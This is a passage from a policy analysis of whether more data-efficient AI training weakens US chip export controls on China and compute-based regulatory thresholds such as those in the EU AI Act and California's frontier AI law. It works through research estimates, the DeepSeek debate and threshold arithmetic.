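Defenders of the argument can reply that some capabilities of concern do not need the largest models. If a smaller model is enough for a particular kind of cyberattack, the relevant multiplier is the one measured at that smaller scale, where the evidence is better. This is a fair point, but it limits the argument to capabilities that developers can reach with modest compute, which chip controls could do little about in any case.

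### Can Chinese developers get the data?

Much of the best public training text is free to download, including FineWeb-Edu, DataComp-LM and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. Chinese developers also make their own, such as Meituan's CuraWeb. US rules control the export of chips but not of these corpora. The January 2025 rule did control trained models' parameters, but BIS never enforced it and formally withdrew most of it, including that control, in November.

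Public text is only part of what developers use, though. American companies also buy large amounts of private data from experts and build their own environments for reinforcement learning. A Chinese developer can't download these. It can hire its own experts, which doesn't require chips, but it also has to work out which data help. If that takes a great deal of compute, chip controls slow progress in data efficiency too.

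*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute such research has needed. Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements behind two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the operations in the experiments that each original paper reported. Nine of the 36 took negligible compute, mostly because they do the same mathematics faster and so need no full training run to check the result. Researchers limited to eight H100s, or to the total operations used to train GPT-2, could still have developed about half of the 36. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow this kind of progress in rival countries.

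Two of the improvements involve data curation. The experiments on removing duplicate lines from web text took 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The experiments on finishing a training run with high-quality data, for which Barnett cites the DataComp-LM paper, took 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP. A company with 10,000 H200s could repeat the first set in about 11 minutes and the second in about eight hours, if its chips ran as efficiently as those in the DataComp-LM runs.

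These figures underestimate the compute that research uses, because papers rarely report failed experiments and Barnett didn't count later work to confirm that an idea holds at larger scale. The omitted compute is probably large, since final training runs use only a small share of developers' research compute. But researchers with fewer chips might run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

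Barnett found that the number of operations required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year for improvements that needed more than negligible compute. If this continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, or about 640,000 H100-hours. That would occupy 10,000 chips for almost three days. It is easy to free up that much time once, but not dozens of times a year, so chip controls could slow this research more in the future than they have so far.

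### Do small experiments find the best ideas?

Chip controls would also slow research if the best improvements worked only in large models, since developers with few chips might never discover them. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. They tested five improvements, one at a time, in small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each model for 50,000 steps on OpenWebText. They calculated the compute multiplier by dividing 50,000 by the number of steps the improved model needed to match the ordinary model's final loss. If the improved model never reached that loss, they compared the two models at the improved model's best loss.

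| Change to the model | Expected to help | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (keeps values inside the network in a stable range) | At any scale | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to represent word order) | At any scale | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to calculate attention) | At any scale | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | At any scale | 3.48 | 1.80 |
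| Multi-query attention (uses less memory) | At large scale | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (relates each token to fewer others) | At large scale | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that chip controls can slow progress but not stop it, because researchers can find some useful improvements with very little compute. They also estimate from earlier papers that the most valuable improvements, such as the Transformer, tend to need scale.

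The experiment gives only weak support for this division. The improvements expected to help at any scale lost about half of their combined benefit when the model doubled in size. The two expected to need scale did better in the larger model but still saved no compute. Both models were tiny, and the runs stopped long before the models had finished learning. The experiment also didn't test improvements to data. It shows that small experiments can find real savings, but not whether savings from better data would last in a large model.

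Sanderson and colleagues point out that a developer with many chips can also run more of these small experiments. Ideas that are easy to test don't necessarily favour the side with less compute, unless the other side publishes its findings.

### When the data come from American models

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation during talks in July as a standard technique.

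Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts are anonymous, and each suits the side it comes from. If distillation is the main reason, Chinese developers look less capable, and Washington can defend its chip controls by attributing the narrower gap to distillation instead.

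Distillation is the strongest case for the third premise, because the training data is produced on an American company's chips. A Chinese developer benefits from the compute used to train the stronger model and generate its answers, and needs chips only to train and run its own model. Chip export controls don't directly prevent this.

Distillation also helps only the developer that is behind, whereas most other gains in data efficiency can help both sides. It can therefore narrow the gap, but a developer that relies on it has to wait for someone else to build the stronger model. That developer would also lose its source if the American company kept its best model private or blocked its account. A government that wanted to limit distillation would have to control access to models rather than hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) suggests a similar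 approach, with limits on who may send queries to a model, what they may ask and how much.

### Denying a capability or keeping a lead

The fourth premise assumes the controls are meant to keep certain capabilities out of China. This aim is absolute, because success doesn't depend on what American models can do. A relative aim would be to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, however good both become.

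The official texts include both relative and absolute aims. The relative ones are in the January rule, which refers to the need to maintain "technological superiority" and sets conditions partly meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities don't exceed those of the United States. The November rule refers to the risk that Chinese organizations could use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy through computer networks or spread disinformation. Preventing this is an absolute aim, because a model that can help with such things is dangerous even if American models are better.

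The table below illustrates the difference for a Chinese developer with a tenth of its American rival's compute, assuming neither side gets new chips. The yearly gain of 1.51 is Patel and Han's figure for better data alone, and 3 is roughly the rate Barnett uses for all improvements in training methods. The last column gives the ratio of the American developer's effective compute to the Chinese developer's when the Chinese developer reaches its rival's current level.

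| Yearly gain, Chinese developer | Yearly gain, American developer | Years to reach the rival's present level | American advantage by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 1.51 | 5.6 | 10 times |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 10 times |
| 3 | 1.51 | 2.1 | 2.4 times |
| 1.51 | 3 | 5.6 | About 460 times |

In the first two rows, better methods defeat the absolute aim after some years but leave the relative advantage unchanged. These are the access effect and the performance effect applied to two countries. The third row could describe successful distillation, and the fourth an American developer with valuable private data.

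Even if the aim is purely absolute, a temporary control can be useful to the extent that people use the delay to prepare. For example, if a model could help attackers break into power grids, delaying it by two years would give grid operators time to fix the weaknesses, perhaps with help from the more capable American models.

Faster progress can also weaken a relative aim when both sides gain equally, if what matters is how long the United States has a capability to itself. The American developer is ten times ahead in both of the first two rows, but that is a lead of 5.6 years in the first and only 2.1 years in the second.

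The argument that better data weakens the controls therefore holds for only some of their aims. For the others, better data can strengthen the controls, because it makes each chip worth more to both sides. If each chip produces four times as much effective compute, a developer that can't buy 1,000 chips loses as much as 4,000 would have provided before.

### The dispute over DeepSeek

The best-known evidence for the argument is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training it cost $5.6 million. Sanderson and colleagues report that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, so the reported cost leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the data. Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, 11 times as many.

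Chatham House argues that the controls limited Chinese companies' computing resources but didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model for far less than its American competitors. It attributes this to better use of memory and to synthetic data "rather than access to the most advanced chips". On this view, controls that focus on hardware will keep failing, because developers adapt to them.

RAND drew the opposite lesson in February 2025. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, which the first rules allowed, and had built a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the controls began. The H100 has 6.7 times the computing performance of the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China after October 2023. Training V3 on H20s would have taken roughly 19 million chip-hours. RAND also rejected the idea that a shortage of chips produces better research, arguing that if it did, start-ups with little compute would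 be leading the field.

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early 2025, describes efficient methods as complementing compute rather than replacing it. It predicted that developers outside China would use DeepSeek's methods to build larger models without cutting their budgets. OpenAI's rapid growth in compute since then fits the prediction, though efficiency may not be the reason. Rhodium sees R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, as more important for spreading capabilities. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and a detailed account of its training, so developers everywhere could build on it.

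RAND and Rhodium are more persuasive about what V3 shows about chip controls, because a model trained on H800s doesn't show what DeepSeek would have done without those chips. But Chatham House is right that counting chips is a poor way to predict what a developer can build. An elevenfold gain in efficiency would more than make up for a chip that is 6.7 times slower, at least until rivals with the faster chips adopted the same methods.

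The case is also weak evidence about the effect of better data. Chatham House names synthetic data as a cause without measuring its effect, while Sanderson and colleagues credit the model's design and its use of less precise arithmetic. They also warn that their comparison of training times doesn't account for differences in the training data or the chips. It is therefore unclear how much of the factor of 11 comes from better data.

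### What chips do besides training

All five steps concern the compute needed to train a model to a given level. A developer also needs chips to try out ideas, produce data and serve its users, and a shortage limits all three at once. RAND points out that deployment also improves models, because a model in use can generate synthetic data and refine its reasoning.

A company whose only advanced chips were 10,000 H200s could repeat the training run for Llama 3.1 405B in about 100 days if it used all of them, or in 25 days if better data gave it a multiplier of 4. But that would leave no advanced chips for its customers or researchers. With 5% of its chips, roughly the share that OpenAI used for final training runs in 2025, the same run would take more than five years, or almost a year and a half with the better data. The large Chinese internet companies also have other chips, so they are in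 a better position than this hypothetical company.

A shortage is probably hardest to avoid in serving users, because a company can postpone a training run but can't make customers wait weeks for an answer. Reasoning models made the problem worse, since they do better when they generate more text before answering. The November rule addresses this by restricting the computing power used to run advanced models as well as to train them. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop and deploy such models.

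Better data can also ease this shortage, because it allows smaller models. With the 70% saving per answer from the earlier example, a Chinese company could serve about three times as many users with the same chips. Its American competitors have many more chips and could make the same saving, so better data again helps the company meet a fixed need but not compete for users worldwide.

A company with 10,000 H100-class chips could easily rewrite web pages into training data. At the rates reported earlier, those chips could write the FinePhrase corpus in about an hour and a half and the REWIRE corpus, which takes much more compute, in 35 hours. Reinforcement learning is harder to do with limited chips, since a model may make many long attempts at every task. Chip controls will therefore hold a developer back more if more of its data comes from reinforcement learning, but companies rarely publish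 that share.

### Six to nine months behind

Senators who wrote to the Commerce Department on 12 November 2026 cited estimates that China's most advanced AI is six to nine months behind America's, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Critics can take such a short gap as proof that the controls have failed, while supporters can say that without the controls China would have caught up or moved ahead.

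Neither side can learn much about the effect of better data from this gap. Chinese developers have also used smuggled and rented chips, improved their model designs and distilled American models. American developers improved their data over the same period. The export rules have changed several times since 2022, and Chinese companies still had chips from before each change, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of one consistent policy either.

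Converting the delay from months into compute still doesn't show how much better data has helped Chinese developers. If the leading developers' compute grows 2.5 times a year and their methods improve 3 times a year, their effective compute grows 7.5 times a year. A developer seven and a half months behind then has about 3.5 times less effective compute. If methods improve 10 times a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the same delay leaves it with about 7.5 times less. Better data on the Chinese side could account for some, all or none of the difference between either figure and the actual ratio of chips.

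A more direct test would be to train the same model design with equal compute on data from a Chinese developer and on data from an American one. Researchers can do this with public corpora such as CuraWeb and Nemotron-CC, but the leading companies in both countries keep most of their training data secret. Governments could ask companies to share the results of such tests confidentially, but the US government would have no easy way to get them from Chinese developers.

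## Compute thresholds and other rules tied to hardware

Chip export controls limit the hardware a developer can get, while compute thresholds impose duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. As data improve, a developer can match an older model that exceeded the threshold while using less compute, and so avoid the duties. New models trained right at the threshold also become more capable each year.

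### How a fixed threshold ages

If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor g each year, a model that once took C FLOP takes C/g^t after t years. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. It uses two values of g from earlier sections, 1.51 for better data alone and 3 for all improvements in training, as illustrations rather than forecasts.

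| Years later | FLOP needed at 1.51 times a year | FLOP needed at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 6.6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

The compute used in the largest training runs has also grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that had officially passed 10^25 FLOP, and a handful more that probably had. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass that threshold within months. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss some that are as capable as those it was written for.

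Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. To keep covering every model with a certain dangerous ability, regulators would have to lower it by a factor of about 8 over five years at the first rate in the table, or about 240 at the second. To keep covering only the most advanced models, they would have to raise it about 1,000-fold over the same period if the compute used in the largest training runs kept quadrupling every year.

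The AI Act has the second purpose. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this level can change over time. A model trained with little compute that only matches the best model of three years ago may therefore fall outside these rules by design, even if it is just as dangerous as that model was.

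### Thresholds and what counts towards them

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider (usually the developer) must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The Commission also treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as publishing a summary of the training data. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

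California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10^26, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

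| Compute used for | EU, under the Commission's guidelines | California's act |
|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data | Counts, including text later discarded | Not mentioned |
| Writing synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Not mentioned |

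The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments, and it was due to take effect in 2027.

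### A model that synthetic data pushes over the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 6.5 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this takes 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. But 2 trillion of those tokens are synthetic, the better half of 4 trillion generated by a teacher model with 400 billion parameters. Generating the 4 trillion tokens took 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, at 2 operations per parameter per token. The teacher model was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

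| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | 7.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus writing the synthetic text it trained on | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus writing the discarded text | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Plus training the teacher | 4.7 × 10^25 | Yes |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the third total applies if the synthetic text is private, so the model is covered. If the text is public, the first total applies, and an identical model is not covered. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. Developers can therefore avoid the threshold by publishing their synthetic data, though this would also give it to their competitors.

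An expert study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, proposes a different test, under which compute counts if it directly updates the model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Compute used to generate text with a separate teacher would not count, because that text could be reused to train other models, so the model in the example would not be covered. Selecting data during training, as JEST does, would count because the choice depends on what the model has already learned.

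The guidelines allow compute estimates to be off by up to 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold, for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25. The same problem would arise in California at ten times the compute, and the act there has no rule for handling it.

### Fine-tuning by someone else

The Commission generally treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold can miss large improvements from fine-tuning on good data, which can take far less compute. The fine-tuning for s1, described earlier, took a few millionths of the compute used to train its base model. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data with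 about 2% of the original compute.

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for leaving fine-tuning out of the compute count, partly because it usually took about 1% of the compute of the main run and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. That argument is weaker now, because a year later Erben and colleagues (Heim among them) put the share at about 20% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. All of these shares are well below a third, so a company could change a model's abilities a great deal without becoming its provider under this test.

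### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a quick first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before starting it, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so the rules mostly don't affect small developers. Heim and Koessler argue that exceeding the threshold should lead to reporting and testing, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs.

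*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the broader case for regulating compute. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data centre, which is hard to hide. Governments can count chips, trace them to the few companies that make them, and deny someone access to them. Governments could therefore also set up an international register of AI chips or require cloud companies to report large training runs. The 2023 executive order also required reports on large computing clusters.

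Better data also weakens rules for reporting large clusters, as it does the export rule's limit on rented chips, because developers can do the same training on clusters too small to report. But a cluster's total capacity includes the compute used to run experiments and generate synthetic data, which a threshold for a single model can leave out.

### The case against

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is to act as a first filter that can be crude if better tests follow. Those tests can clear models that the filter catches by mistake, but they don't help with models that it misses, because nobody is then required to test them.

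Heim and Koessler also argue that thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute usually gets a weaker model. That holds only if the training method stays the same. A developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could use data that halves the compute needed, train with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP and get the same performance without the EU duties. Erben and colleagues expect thresholds to push developers towards such methods. Using them is not dishonest, and developers would have a financial reason to do so even without the thresholds.

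The European think tank CERRE (2025) objects to judging models by any single number. It sees the compute thresholds as a departure from the AI Act's original approach, which was technology-neutral and based on how a system would be used.

### Revising the number

The simplest response to these criticisms is to update the threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission do this, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the year's priorities. But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi.

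Most of the pressure on the EU's compute threshold has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP, with two reviews a year, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That would exclude Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of about 1.7 between reviews, which regulators could keep up with. If they become ten times as efficient each year, it falls by a factor of about 3.2.

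Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods give regulators reasons both to lower and to raise the compute threshold. Lowering it keeps dangerous abilities covered, but it also extends the rules to start-ups and universities and gives regulators many more models to check.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact. The Commission has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts who can alert it to such models. This is the Act's main protection against risky models that efficient training keeps below the threshold, but it depends on someone noticing them. Providers of models above the threshold can argue that their model is not among the most advanced. The Commission advises them to describe their data curation when they do, so data quality is already relevant to the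 legal test.

### Testing the model or looking at the developer

Regulators could also measure capabilities directly. One proposal in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines a model's scores on several benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and compares the result with that of a reference model. Such a test would identify a capable model even if its training used little compute.

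But regulators can only test a model after at least some of its training, and a developer can deliberately make it score badly. Better control over data makes this easier. In the benchmark-matching experiments described earlier, choosing text that resembled a test raised scores on it, so a developer could lower scores by leaving such text out. The model might still be capable in ways the test doesn't measure.

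Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, in case the developer has hidden part of the training. Honest developers with excellent data would also come under suspicion, but by investigating them regulators would at least learn how much compute good data can save.

Another option is to regulate developers by their size or spending. Better data doesn't reduce a company's revenue, so California's $500 million revenue threshold won't become less effective as its compute threshold will. However, the state applies the revenue threshold only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold. A threshold for total research spending would also count experiments and synthetic data, which take far more of the budget than final training runs. But it wouldn't cover a small developer that reaches a dangerous capability with little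 money.

The number of users is another possible measure. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* notes that using this measure could bring many more providers under the rules. The measure is also of little use before release, when a model has no users.

### The time between the first developer and the rest

A compute threshold is most useful when a capability is new. The performance effect usually brings it first to the developers with the most compute, in runs well above the threshold, and the access effect later lets someone train an equally capable model below it. If the first run took C FLOP and the threshold is T, this takes t = ln(C/T)/ln(g) years:

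| First run (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Years at 1.51 times a year | Years at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 10^27 | 10^25 | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 10^27 | 10^26 | 5.6 | 2.1 |

At these rates, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 shortens the period of full coverage by two to six years, but it gives regulators the smaller workload that Erben and colleagues want for them.

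Governments can use this time, like a delay from export controls, to prepare defences. Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring the leading developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. Defence is harder in biology than in computer security, because an attacker may keep the advantage even when defenders have the better model.

The interval can also be much shorter than the formula predicts. If the first developer publishes its model's parameters, others have the capability immediately. Distillation can produce a similar model below the threshold within months, particularly as the EU does not count the compute used to train the teacher model.

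### Controlling data instead

If better data lets developers avoid rules on compute, governments could try to control the data, but data is generally much harder to control than chips. Sastry and colleagues explain that data, like algorithms and trained models, is easy to share, and one person's use doesn't stop anyone else's. The 6 TB DataComp-LM corpus fits on a single large hard disk, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Each chip can be in only one place, and making another requires one of the world's most specialized factories.

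The case for controlling data is strongest in biology, where compute thresholds work badly. Heim and Koessler note that specialized biological models typically use about 100 times less compute than general-purpose ones and depend much more on the quality of their data. At the speed of the DataComp-LM runs, 64 H100 chips could reach the revoked order's biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP in about six weeks. Many laboratories could afford that, so a threshold low enough to cover dangerous models would also apply to a lot of harmless research.

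In 2026, biosecurity researchers proposed restricting access to a small share of biological data and leaving the rest open. The main concern is data that link changes in a virus's genes to dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads. Approved scientists could still use these data, for instance on secure computers that don't allow downloads.

Control is feasible here because much of the most worrying data doesn't exist yet or isn't public. Producing it takes virus samples, skilled staff and specialized laboratories. Governments and funders already supervise these, so they can set conditions before anyone publishes the results. None of this applies to ordinary web text, or to data anyone can recreate by simulation, such as the molecular energies in ANI-1x. Private examples written by experts fall in between, because companies already guard them but a competitor may recover part of their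 value by distilling the model trained on them.

Data efficiency weakens these controls as well. If a new method makes each example ten times as useful, a leaked tenth of a restricted dataset is as useful to a developer as the whole dataset was before. A laboratory working in secret would also need only a tenth as many experiments to produce its own data.
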